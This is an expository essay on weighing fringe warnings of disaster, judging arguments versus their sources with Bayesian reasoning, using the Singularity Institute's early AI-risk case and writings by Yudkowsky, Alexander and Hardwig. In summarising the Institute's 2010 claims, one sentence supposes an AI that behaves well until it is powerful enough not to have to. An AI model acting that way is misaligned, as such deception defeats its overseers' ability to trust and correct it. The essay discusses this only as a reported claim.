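# Judging an argument or judging its source: fringe warnings of disaster and the early case for AI risk

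## Two ways of judging a warning, and the case examined

A fringe risk claim is a warning of large-scale disaster from people whom the relevant specialists do not recognise or mostly ignore. People who hear such a warning usually lack the training to check it, and the specialists who could check it have seldom published an opinion. A well-documented example is the warning about artificial intelligence (AI) that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity, issued between 2000 and 2010. The charity renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

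A person who came across this warning in 2010 could read the Institute's case in a few pages. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) claimed that an AI able to improve itself could far surpass human intelligence and, with the wrong goals, cause human extinction. The lead author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had helped found the Institute and drew a salary from it. He had never attended college, as Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* later mentioned.

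Our person in 2010 could judge the warning by direct evaluation, which means checking a claim's premises, inferences and evidence. They might ask whether a machine that improved its own design would keep speeding up or soon run out of easy improvements. They could also use source evaluation, which means judging a claim by facts about who makes it, such as credentials, track record, motives and manner. They might then ask whether AI researchers cited Yudkowsky, whether he had finished his earlier projects, and what he stood to gain if people believed him. Most people probably do some of each without distinguishing them.

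A bounded observer, meaning a reader with limited time, knowledge and skill, cannot check everything. The 2010 summary is short, but much of it rests on about two dozen other works, and its background includes ten years of mailing-list discussion, several long technical documents and hundreds of blog posts. A bounded observer has to decide how much of this to read and what to conclude from the part they read.

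### Prior, odds and likelihood ratio

Both methods yield evidence, and probability theory supplies a common scale for it. A person's prior is the probability that they give to a claim before considering the evidence in question. Odds express the same thing as a ratio of chances for to chances against, so a probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects the three:

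new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts at odds of 1 to 99 that a claim is true, then learns a fact that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The new odds are 4 to 99, a probability of 4/103, or about 4%.

Counting cases leads to the same figure. Imagine 10,000 warnings of disaster, of which 100 are true. Suppose that 40% of the people behind the true warnings have published in a peer-reviewed journal, against 10% of the people behind the false ones. Then 40 true warnings and 990 false ones come from published authors, and 40 out of 1,030 is again about 4%. Publication has quadrupled the odds, and the warning is still very probably false. (These figures are invented for the illustration, and the prior of 1% is not an estimate for AI. With real warnings a person has to guess such numbers, which is a large part of the difficulty.)

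Evidence can also lower the odds. A trait four times as common among false warnings as among true ones has a likelihood ratio of one quarter, and would move the same person from odds of 1 to 99 down to 1 to 396, a probability of about a quarter of one per cent. A trait equally common in both groups has a ratio of one and should not change the odds, however striking it looks. To move from 1 to 99 to even odds, the person would need evidence with a combined ratio of 99. Three facts with a ratio of four each fall short (4 × 4 × 4 = 64) and a fourth is enough, but only if each fact adds something that the others do not already imply.

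In direct evaluation, the evidence is that a person looked for a flaw in the argument and did not find one. Its likelihood ratio depends on how often that person would miss the flaw in a bad argument. In source evaluation, the evidence is a fact about the author, and its ratio depends on how much more common that fact is among people whose warnings are right than among people whose warnings are wrong. Both ratios can vary. For example, an expert and a novice can miss the same error in a paper, but the expert is entitled to more confidence in the argument because experts usually miss fewer errors.

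### The Singularity Institute from 2000 to 2010

The Institute began as a project to build the kind of machine it later warned about. On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a plan in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* to use open-source software development to start an AI industry and so reach the Singularity, by which the Institute meant the technological creation of intelligence greater than human. The target date was 2010, if work began soon. Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' online chronology, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On their first tax return, they wrote that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". When the Institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt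 status* described its long-term purpose as implementing the Singularity directly.

The Institute used "Friendly" to describe a very capable AI whose designers have made sure that its goals remain good for humans, so safety was a topic from early on. In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) asked whether a mind at or above human level would act benevolently, and described the design features that Yudkowsky thought would make it do so. At this stage, though, he treated safety as one design problem within a project that he thought should go ahead.

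In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have been lethal. He had already accepted that an AI needed to be Friendly, he wrote, but without really believing that the project could fail. He now decided that he was not ready to write code and should not proceed until he knew that it was safe.

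This recollection was written about six years after the event, but a document from the time partly supports it. *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004), the charity's bulletin for May 2004, still gave the aim as producing the world's first artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with broad abilities rather than skill at one task. Tyler Emerson, then the executive director, reported that the theoretical framework was nearly complete and that the Institute was looking for programmers. He also stated that the Institute's policy was not to start a project that might threaten human existence until someone had proved that the net result would be good for humanity.

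The aim lasted through the decade. In its tax returns from 2007, the Institute gave its purpose as developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI and fostering a research community around it. In 2008 it made a grant that helped found OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. In 2010 it added the wider purpose of improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology. A person who encountered the Institute that year was therefore hearing a warning from people who also hoped to build general AI one day.

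#### Who wrote and who read

Yudkowsky wrote most of what the Institute's audience read. The first regular outlet was SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), a mailing list that opened in February 2000 and covered subjects including superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described the list as moderated and meant more for advanced topics than for going over the basics, which probably did little to attract sceptical newcomers.

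A wider readership came through a blog on a different subject. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning, and he and Yudkowsky became its main contributors. As *A Brief History of LessWrong* recounts, Yudkowsky wrote daily posts there that became known as the Sequences. In February 2009 he used them as the first material for a new community blog, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal site. Some of LessWrong's users came from SL4, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*.

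The posts were largely about how to think, but they also helped the Institute recruit. Yudkowsky had told the SL4 list in 2003 that he hoped to write a book on rationality to attract the programmers the Institute needed. In its review of 2009, which Timelines quotes, the Institute called LessWrong a key venue for recruitment and noted that many of its Visiting Fellows, mostly students on short research stays, had first discovered the organisation there. Yudkowsky had largely gathered the LessWrong audience himself, so someone who found a good deal of agreement with the Institute there in 2010 should have given that agreement less weight than the same amount elsewhere.

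The Singularity Summits reached a wider audience. The Institute held the first of these public conferences at Stanford University in May 2006 and four more by the end of 2010. In *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, Fox (2008) forwarded to SL4 a press release that listed Intel's chief technology officer and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as the main attractions.

By 2010 Yudkowsky was no longer the only author. Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon, who both co-wrote the 2010 summary, were also presenting papers and talks at academic meetings. Even so, AI specialists seem to have paid little attention. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Institute staff in February 2011, and wrote in his notes that his impression was that the better-known people who ought to be able to judge the arguments mostly ignored them. He added that he knew very little about AI research. A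 notable exception was the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's leading AI textbook, which mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky in December 2009. On the whole, though, the Institute's warning fits the definition of a fringe risk claim.

#### Who paid

At first the money came from a few enthusiasts. Emerson listed the donors for March and April 2004, who ranged from supporters giving $10 a month to one who gave $7,000. Emerson also appealed for $10,000 in matching funds to pay Yudkowsky what he called a subsistence salary. Then, in the winter of 2005 to 2006, the investor Peter Thiel agreed to match up to $100,000 of donations.

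The Institute's tax filings show that it came to depend on a few people. Reinhart (2011), an outsider deciding whether to donate, examined the returns for 2002 to 2009 in *SIAI—An Examination*. He found that Thiel and several other large donors supplied most of the revenue, though he had expected a broad base of small donors. In 2007, three people gave a total of $323,000: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Reinhart concluded openly in favour of donating. Staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that the Institute was spending around $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. On those rough figures, Thiel supplied between a third and a half of its income.

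### What the Institute claimed

In their 2010 summary, Yudkowsky and colleagues make five main claims. First, an AI as good as humans at AI research could repeatedly improve its own intelligence and soon far exceed human ability, a process that the mathematician I. J. Good had named the "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Second, this could happen faster than researchers and policy-makers could prepare for it. Third, such an AI would not need malice to be dangerous, because for many possible goals it would have uses for the resources that humans need to survive, and it might behave well until it was powerful enough not to have to. Fourth, nobody knows when such an AI will arrive or can rule out its arrival within the next few decades. Fifth, the best protection is to work out in advance how to build an AI whose goals are good for humans and stay good while it rewrites itself.

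### Three questions that readers often merged

A reader of those five sentences may want to know whether the danger is real, whether this group understands it, or whether the group deserves money. In 2010 people often argued about all three questions at once, and their answer to one tended to determine their answers to the others.

An exchange on GiveWell's blog shows how this happened. In *Singularity Summit*, a short post from June 2010, Karnofsky judged the risk and the Institute separately. He believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the discussion, but he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor. In the comments, one reader asked whether any charity for people alive today could match one that achieved even a fairly small reduction in the risk of human extinction. Karnofsky accepted the point as literally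 stated, but objected that people moved too quickly from there to the conclusion that the existing charities in this field were the best ones to support. Anyone who laughed off the danger because they found the people warning of it odd made the opposite leap, from a judgment of the source to a judgment of the argument.

Keeping the questions apart matters because different facts bear on each. Whether the danger is real depends on how machines work and how AI develops, and the answer would be the same if the Institute had never existed. The group's quality is relevant to that question only as evidence. Suppose someone's odds of danger rose from 1 to 99 up to 4 to 99 purely because the Institute raised the alarm, and they then learned that its staff would have raised it whether or not there was any danger. That discovery returns the odds to 1 to 99. To go lower, they would need reason to think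 such a group is more likely to sound the alarm when there is no danger than when there is.

Whether the group understands the danger is partly a question about its members, so their training and past work bear on it much more directly than on whether the danger is real. The two questions can also have different answers. The Institute could have been right that advanced AI was dangerous but wrong about Friendly AI as the remedy. Karnofsky took roughly this position in February 2011. He agreed that unfriendly AI threatened human existence, but his intuition was that the Institute's particular work would not help, and he doubted that it had the right team.

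Whether to donate depends partly on facts that have nothing to do with AI, such as what an extra gift would pay for. In the same interview, the Institute's staff said they had no immediate plans for more funding, although their needs could change. Even a person who fully accepted both the danger and the group's understanding of it could reasonably have given their money to someone else that year.

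## When a full argument makes the speaker's credentials irrelevant

If a reader checks an argument and also looks up its author, multiplying the likelihood ratios from the two will often count the same evidence twice. Yudkowsky explained why in a December 2007 blog post, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He concluded that someone who fully knows the arguments can learn very little more from the standing of the person making them.

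### Four statements and a sprinkler

The post begins with a listener called Arthur, who hears a famous geologist, Barry, make a surprising statement about rocks without giving reasons. Arthur thinks it 90% likely to be true. Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes, makes an equally surprising statement about rocks, and Arthur thinks it 10% likely. Arthur also hears two statements about physics from speakers whose credentials he does not know. David supports his with a detailed explanation and references, and Arthur gives it 90%. Ernie's explanation contains several unsupported steps, and Arthur gives his statement 10%. Both David and Ernie say they have given the best explanation they can.

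So far, authority and argument seem to carry equal weight. Arthur then asks everyone for the information he is missing. Barry and Charles produce full technical cases that are equally good, and their references check out. David and Ernie turn out to have roughly the same credentials, whether both are physicists or both are clowns. Yudkowsky wrote that if Arthur can follow the technical arguments, he should still find David far more plausible than Ernie, but should give Barry at best a minor advantage over Charles.

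The percentages alone cannot explain this difference. If one fact on its own would make a claim 90% likely and another on its own would make it 9% likely, those two numbers don't determine how likely the claim is given both facts. That depends on how the facts are related.

Yudkowsky's example is a garden sprinkler that runs for ten minutes at a time. The pavement is slippery from one minute after the sprinkler starts until just after it stops, so P(slippery | sprinkler) is 90%. The sprinkler is on for 10% of the night, so P(slippery | night) is 9%. Someone who knows both that it is night and that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, exactly as if they knew only about the sprinkler. Night affects the pavement only by making the sprinkler more or less likely to be on:

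night → sprinkler → slippery pavement

One fact screens off a second from a third if, once a person knows the first, the second gives them no further information about the third. For example, once a person knows that the sprinkler is on, learning that it is night gives them no further information about whether the pavement is slippery.

The direction of the arrows matters. If someone rolls two dice, seeing the first doesn't help an observer predict the second. But an observer who knows that the total is 7 can infer from a 6 on the first die that the second shows 1. Knowing the total connects the dice because the total is an effect of both, not a step on a path from one to the other.

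### From truth to argument to expert belief

Yudkowsky drew the same kind of chain for authority:

truth → quality of the argument → expert belief

If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who encounter those arguments tend to accept it. A person who knows only that an expert believes something can reason backwards, from the belief to the probable existence of good evidence and from there to the probable truth of the claim. But a person who already knows how good the argument is has no use for the first of those steps:

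P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Yudkowsky read this equation off the diagram with a rule called d-separation, for which he referred readers to two books by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Counting cases gives the same result. Take 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and suppose that 80 of the true claims have good arguments behind them but only 20 of the false ones do. An expert who goes by the argument alone accepts 90% of the claims with good arguments and 10% of those with weak ones. (The figures are invented.)

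| What the reader knows | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good argument, expert agrees | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Good argument, expert disagrees | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Weak argument, expert agrees | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Weak argument, expert disagrees | 18 | 72 | 20% |

The expert accepts 74 true claims and 26 false ones, so a reader who knows only that the expert agrees should be 74% confident, up from 50%. A reader who knows that the argument is good should be 80% confident whether or not the expert agrees. Knowing that the argument is good reduces the likelihood ratio of the expert's agreement from about 2.8 (74 divided by 26) to exactly 1.

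When an expert's only evidence about a claim is the argument for it, the expert's acceptance adds no information beyond the quality of that argument. Among claims with equally good arguments, the expert accepts true and false ones at the same rate, so the expert's acceptance doesn't help anyone tell which are true.

Yudkowsky had no degree, so he had something to gain if readers believed that a full argument makes the speaker's credentials irrelevant. But the derivation is short enough for most readers to check in full, and once they have, his interest in the result no longer matters by the argument's own logic.

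### What the reader needs to have

The equation holds only if the reader understands the argument, has checked it, and has all the evidence that persuaded the speaker. Yudkowsky wrote that technical arguments are "just impressive noises" to a listener who cannot follow them, and that the listener's belief then depends heavily on who is speaking. Readers can also think they follow an argument when they do not. Arthur checks what Barry and Charles tell him by looking up their references. If he had taken the references on trust, he would still have been relying on each speaker's honesty and care, and Barry's reputation would have remained somewhat relevant.

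Having all the evidence is probably the hardest condition to meet. Yudkowsky set Ernie's credentials aside only by assuming that Ernie had disclosed everything, including each step of his reasoning and any authorities he had listened to. A commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* objected that the diagram uses one label for both the arguments that convinced the expert and the argument the expert then gives the reader. In practice these always differ a little, so a reader who has only the second does not fully know what convinced the expert.

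Yudkowsky made two concessions. One was that good authorities are more likely to know of any counterevidence, and hearing the evidence that a lesser authority considered cannot make up for what that person missed. In the table, 100 claims have good arguments, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. Suppose that unpublished experiments refute ten of the false ones. An expert who knows about the experiments, and who accepts every other claim with a good argument, accepts 90 claims, including all 80 true ones. A reader who has found the argument good should be 89% confident in the claim if this expert agrees, and should reject it if the expert does not. The expert's opinion adds information because it reflects the experiments as well as the argument that the reader saw.

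He also conceded that few arguments reduce to pure mathematics, and that judging whether a step is strong may take intuitions that a reader could acquire only through the same thirty years of experience. Another commenter pointed out that expertise can matter even in mathematics. A high-school student might check every step of a proof and find nothing wrong, but if a mathematician then glanced at it and called it invalid, the student would be unwise to trust their own check.

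For these reasons Yudkowsky thought it legitimate to trust a statement about Bayesian probability slightly more if it came from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than if it came from Yudkowsky himself. But he thought a strong enough argument could easily outweigh this advantage, and mentioned that he had found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, who ran the blog with Yudkowsky, replied in the comments that the conditions rarely hold. He wrote that people in only a few technical fields can present a full technical case to a sizeable audience able to understand it, and even they seldom bother to. When they seem to, the arguments they present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them.

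Yudkowsky agreed that this was "surely true" but also argued that people by default give too much credence to authority when they could partly evaluate the arguments, and that experts, too, follow the herd and overlook mathematical errors. He concluded that it would be wiser, as a general habit, to rely more on argument wherever possible. But he thought it would be a mistake to believe a non-expert's plausible words over mathematics that one cannot understand. He also thought that on global warming, where a huge number of observations bear on the answer, people who tried to check the evidence themselves would do even worse than people who tried to pick the right authority.

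His reply defends a habit that is good only if people defer too much. Another commenter in the thread doubted any overall bias in either direction, and nobody produced data. The advice also assumes that a partial check is useful. It often is, but one bad step can ruin an argument, and a reader who has verified nine steps out of ten may have missed it. A commenter made much the same point in 2024, adding that popular cranks are good at presenting what look like flaws in the experts' case.

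Hanson's objection doesn't refute the derivation, but it means the derivation applies in far fewer cases. The Institute's 2010 summary, for example, relied too heavily on other works to count as a full technical case, so someone who had read only the summary still had good reason to ask who wrote it. That reason would have weakened as they read and checked more of those works.

### Could authority screen off argument instead?

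One commenter accused Yudkowsky of assuming what he set out to prove. By rearranging a few words, the commenter wrote, one could argue just as plausibly that authority screens off evidence. Medieval scholars, on this commenter's account, had believed something of the kind, holding that authority is what makes evidence count as evidence. (Another commenter disputed the history and pointed out that medieval writers criticised Aristotle at length.)

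Reversing the result would require a different chain:

truth → expert belief → argument

If this were the right diagram, a reader who knew what the expert believed would learn nothing more from the argument. The mathematics works equally well for both chains, so the commenter was right that it cannot show which is right. Observation can, as a reply in the same thread suggested. Experts often change their beliefs when the evidence changes, but their beliefs never affect the evidence. For example, a rock's age would stay the same even if every geologist changed their mind about it.

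That answers the charge for evidence in the world, but not necessarily for a written argument, because people can write one after making up their minds. A wine taster may recognise a vintage at once and only then think of reasons. Those reasons are an effect of the taster's judgment, and if they contain nothing the taster relied on, the judgment screens them off. It would then be sensible to trust the taster's record and ignore the explanation. So anyone applying Yudkowsky's result to a particular text has to ask whether its author reached the conclusion through the reasons given or found them afterwards.

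### Speakers who choose what to report

Yudkowsky had already described an extreme case of choosing a conclusion first and finding reasons afterwards in *The Bottom Line* (2007). Two sealed boxes, A and B, are up for auction, and one of them contains a diamond. Various signs are evidence of which one it is. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty boxes to have a blue stamp. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever box's owner pays more, and the owner of B makes the higher offer. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour B and leaves out those that favour A.

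Yudkowsky compared this arguer with a curious inquirer, who lists all the signs on both boxes before writing down an estimate, such as 85% for box B. The inquirer's estimate depends on the signs, but the arguer would have written the same conclusion whatever they were, so that conclusion is evidence only of who bid more.

The signs that the arguer lists may still be real. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky considered a speaker who makes only true statements but leaves some things out. He argued that the listener has to take account of both the fact reported and the speaker's choice to report it.

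He illustrated this with a coin that is equally likely to land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky wrote that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything. Each head doubles the odds that it does, and each tail halves them. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing any results, the odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If the speaker's rule was to report every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds fall to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%.

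Buying a used car is a more familiar example. Suppose half of used cars are sound, and there are ten independent checks. A sound car has a 90% chance of passing each check, and a bad car has a 60% chance. The seller truthfully tells the buyer that the car passed four checks.

If the report comes from a mechanic who chose those four checks in advance and did no others, each pass multiplies the odds by 1.5 (90% divided by 60%). Four passes multiply them by about 5, so the buyer should be 84% confident that the car is sound. If it comes instead from a seller who ran all ten checks and would name four passes for any car that had them, the likelihood ratio is barely above 1, because almost every sound car has at least four passes but so do about 95% of bad ones. The buyer should then be about 51% confident.

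Even if the buyer asked for the paperwork on all four checks and found every page genuine, the gap between 84% and 51% would remain, because it comes entirely from how the seller chose what to report. The buyer therefore has to judge the seller as a source even after verifying everything the seller said. A good way to avoid this is for the buyer to pick a few checks and ask for those results.

The small rise above 50% is justified. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) argued that even a clever arguer cannot make a convincing case for many false claims, so a convincing case is still some evidence. A commenter on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* pointed out that a poor case from a motivated speaker therefore counts against the claim. If our seller wanted to name four passes and could find only two, the car must have failed the other eight checks.

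Yudkowsky warned that selective evidence is also an easy excuse for ignoring unwelcome arguments. Even if the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the sun is shining, he wrote, it is still probably daytime. People who already know the best arguments for their own side have no reason to suppose that an opponent is hiding more facts in its favour. Selective evidence is most likely to mislead someone who is new to a subject and has heard only one side. Anyone who first learned about AI risk from the Institute's 2010 summary was in this position. The Institute raised money to act on the summary's conclusion, and its own members had chosen the evidence. They need not have been dishonest, since sincere believers also notice favourable facts more readily. But even after confirming every fact in the summary, a reader would still have needed to find out what a well-informed opponent would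 add.

### Ad hominem arguments and the genetic fallacy

According to Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, logic textbooks typically list three kinds of personal attack: abusing someone's character or intellect, alleging a selfish motive or bias, and complaining that a critic has done the same thing. They typically class all three as fallacies, on the ground that such facts are irrelevant to the merits of the person's position.

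The conclusion is different under screening off, because personal facts start out relevant and become less so as the reader comes to know the argument. Arthur is right to consider Charles's history when Charles gives no reasons, but he would be wrong to hold it against a full technical argument that Arthur had understood and checked. Similarly, someone who had not yet read the Institute's argument could treat Yudkowsky's lack of a PhD as weak evidence against it, but a critic who responded only by pointing out the missing degree would not have addressed the argument.

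The textbook rule is harder to apply to the car seller. Mentioning his commission alleges a selfish motive, but the buyer needs to know about it to interpret his four true statements. The commission explains why he made those statements and left out others, which affects how much weight they deserve, but it doesn't refute any of them. Some teaching material, such as Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies*, allows for this by describing both fallacious and non-fallacious uses of ad hominem arguments.

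The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief by how it came about. The standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who is said to have seen the ring structure of benzene in a dream. In *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the dream no longer matters because experiments have since firmly established the structure. In the terms of his earlier post, the experiments screen off the dream. Before anyone had done them, though, a chemist would have been right to wonder where the idea came from. Yudkowsky held that people without such clear evidence need to consider the origins of ideas, and should distrust speakers who have untrustworthy motives and can offer no arguments apart from their own authority.

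Klement (2002) showed in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that a belief's origins can support it more easily than they can discredit it. If someone formed a belief by a reliable process, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight, the belief is probably true. Learning that they formed it by wishful thinking or by consulting a magic eight-ball (a toy that gives random answers) removes a reason for accepting the belief but is no evidence that it is false. A belief's origins count as evidence against it only if the process that produced it goes wrong more often than chance. Klement's examples of such processes include teenagers determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe.

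Klement added that even a magic eight-ball is right half the time. That is true for questions where yes and no are equally likely to be correct, but a warning of catastrophe may start out much less likely to be correct. A reader who learns that someone arrived at such a warning at random should return to their prior, as they should with an alarm that the Institute would have raised whether or not there was any danger.

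## When the reader cannot tell a good argument from a bad one

A good argument makes its author's credentials irrelevant only to readers who can tell that it is good. Many readers can't, and some of them know it. One was the blogger Scott Alexander, who described in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted with slight edits in 2019) how easily clever writers had misled him. A friend had complained to him that few people have the basic skill of accepting a conclusion once someone gives them a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that this skill would be a terrible idea for most people.

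### Velikovsky and his rivals

When he was young, Alexander read books such as *Ages in Chaos* by Immanuel Velikovsky. Professional archaeologists reject Velikovsky's theories about ancient history, but the book seemed so obviously correct to Alexander that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he read them, they seemed so devastating that he couldn't understand how he had believed Velikovsky. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and believed Velikovsky again, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

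He escaped by reading other cranks, some of whom wrote almost as well as Velikovsky. All of them seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. The story of Noah's Flood could not be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and giant waves from a meteor strike all at once. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years learning the subject, so he chose to believe the archaeology professors. If someone now offered him a good argument that historians were wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he would agree that it made complete sense but refuse to change his mind.

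He called this refusal "epistemic learned helplessness" and recommended it in fields where false arguments convince a reader as easily as true ones. There, finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the reader should stay at their prior.

Reading rival cranks is a clever test because it requires no knowledge of history. If four incompatible theories all convince someone, at least three of the arguments must be flawed. Alexander's experience shows that flawed arguments about ancient history often convinced him. It doesn't quite show that they convinced him as often as sound ones, as a ratio of exactly 1 would require. If he accepted every sound argument and 90% of the flawed ones, the ratio would be about 1.1, which is hardly different from 1 in practice.

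Alexander applied the rule only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about, and still trusted his own reasoning in most cases. He thought less educated people should apply the rule far more often, because almost any politician or salesman could out-argue them. He wrote that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time. He gave no data for those numbers, and they are probably best read as emphasis.

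Commenters in LessWrong's discussion of *Epistemic learned helplessness* suggested why fringe arguments in particular might sound better than they are. People quickly dismiss fringe positions that have feeble arguments, so few others hear of them, and the fringe arguments that do reach a reader tend to be persuasive. Supporters of the mainstream view, meanwhile, have little reason to learn the evidence for it. One commenter accepted plate tectonics without ever having looked up the evidence. He thought he had a good chance of losing a debate with someone who believed that the Earth was shrinking, though a loss would have been very little evidence against plate tectonics.

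### How good a reader has to be

Most readers can judge arguments better than Alexander could about the Bronze Age, but they still miss some errors. Suppose an argument has a 1% chance of being sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Sound arguments convince a certain lay reader 90% of the time, and flawed ones 60% of the time. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (90% divided by 60%), which raises the probability that the argument is sound from 1% to about 1.5%.

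Specialists in the field endorse 80% of sound arguments and 5% of flawed ones. If they have not endorsed this one, the likelihood ratio is 0.21 (20% divided by 95%). The probability that the argument is sound falls to 0.3%, which is lower than before the reader opened the paper.

A much more careful reader might still be convinced by sound arguments 90% of the time, but by flawed ones only 0.1% of the time. Because a sound argument is 900 times as likely to convince this reader as a flawed one, being convinced raises the probability from 1% to 90%, or to 66% if the specialists are silent. The table shows how confident different readers should be in an argument that has convinced them.

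| Flawed arguments that convince the reader | Specialists' view unknown | Specialists endorse it | Specialists silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 20% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 66% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The top row shows the position Alexander described, in which sound and flawed arguments are equally convincing. Only the perfect reader in the bottom row can ignore the specialists. Any other reader who doesn't know the specialists' view must be fooled by less than one in 110 flawed arguments to reach even odds. If the specialists are silent, the limit falls to about one in 520.

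Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the reader and the specialists make their mistakes independently. Among sound arguments, the specialists must be equally likely to endorse those that convince the reader and those that don't, and the same must hold among flawed ones. That assumption fails if the same subtle errors fool both the reader and the specialists. Suppose 100 of 10,000 arguments are sound, and the careful reader accepts 90 of them along with about 10 flawed ones. If the specialists endorse 72 of those 90 sound arguments and, because they miss the same errors, all 10 flawed ones, then an argument that both accept is 88% likely to be sound (72 out of 82), rather than the 99% that multiplying the ratios would give.

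The example also assumes that the specialists have read the argument. If they read only one argument in ten, whatever its quality, they endorse 8% of sound ones and 0.5% of flawed ones. Their silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.92, and the careful reader's confidence drops only from 90% to 89%. Karnofsky thought that qualified people mostly ignored the Singularity Institute's arguments. Their silence was strong evidence against the arguments if they had read them and found them worthless, but very weak evidence if they had never read them.

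The table gives the probability that an argument is sound, not the probability that its conclusion is true, since people also make bad arguments for true conclusions. A reader who decides that an argument for a coming disaster is worthless should go back to what they thought of the danger before reading it.

### How readers can test themselves

The careful reader can be 90% confident in the argument only if they know how careful they are. Suppose someone is 90% sure that flawed arguments fool them just once in a thousand times, but thinks there is a 10% chance that they are an ordinary reader, who is fooled by 60% of them. On average, they should expect to be fooled by about 6% of flawed arguments. Being convinced then raises their confidence in the argument from 1% to only 13%, instead of 90%.

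Commenters on Alexander's original essay disagreed about how much readers can improve at judging arguments. One, who knew some mathematics, wrote that judging strange claims was not so hard. When confused about strong AI (roughly, machines as intelligent as people), this commenter had read papers and textbooks, talked to friends who were AI researchers, and formed a picture that seemed accurate enough. In biomedical papers, the commenter looked for small samples, faulty statistics and claims that needed five hypotheses to hold at once. Another commenter replied that they knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as self-aware and confident but thought global warming was a hoax.

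Another commenter, Chris Hallquist, had followed the debate between creationists and their critics through many rounds of replies, and found that it eventually became clear who was right. Alexander replied that evolution was a special case. He had been so sure of it beforehand that creationist arguments never tempted him, and a community of well-informed people had answered those arguments point by point. Historians rarely do this for pseudohistory, he wrote, and he had never found a mainstream nutritionist who really engaged with advocates of the paleo diet.

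One LessWrong commenter proposed a narrower rule of believing arguments that you understand but not those that you merely can't counter. The rule is sensible, but people who misunderstand an argument often feel that they understand it.

Readers can measure their own judgement by making predictions and checking them, where the facts can settle a question. But Alexander pointed out that crank theories do least well on questions that are easy to test, and a warning about an unprecedented disaster is very hard to test in advance. A good score on easier questions also proves less than it seems to. A reader who is fooled by one flawed argument in fifty still has a 36% chance of judging 50 flawed test arguments without a mistake. For such a reader, being convinced raises the probability from 1% to 31%, far short of 90%.

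### The case for deferring to experts

Philosophers had defended deference well before Alexander, and a person judging the Institute in 2010 could have read two of the best-known papers on the subject. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) began by listing things he believed without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argued that such beliefs can still be rational. A layperson needs good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for the belief, but doesn't need to be able to follow those reasons.

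Hardwig showed that experts depend on each other in the same way. His main example was a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors that reported measurements of short-lived particles. One of the authors, William Bugg, told him that making and improving the equipment had taken about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50. The group that analysed about a third of the data had spent some 60 more. Many of the authors would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. A physicist who insisted on checking everything personally could not have taken part.

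Hardwig concluded from this that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself, and that patients should not diagnose themselves, even after reading up on the problem. In his view, laypeople may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether those objections are good. A layperson may have to accept that an objection fails even if it still seems good to them.

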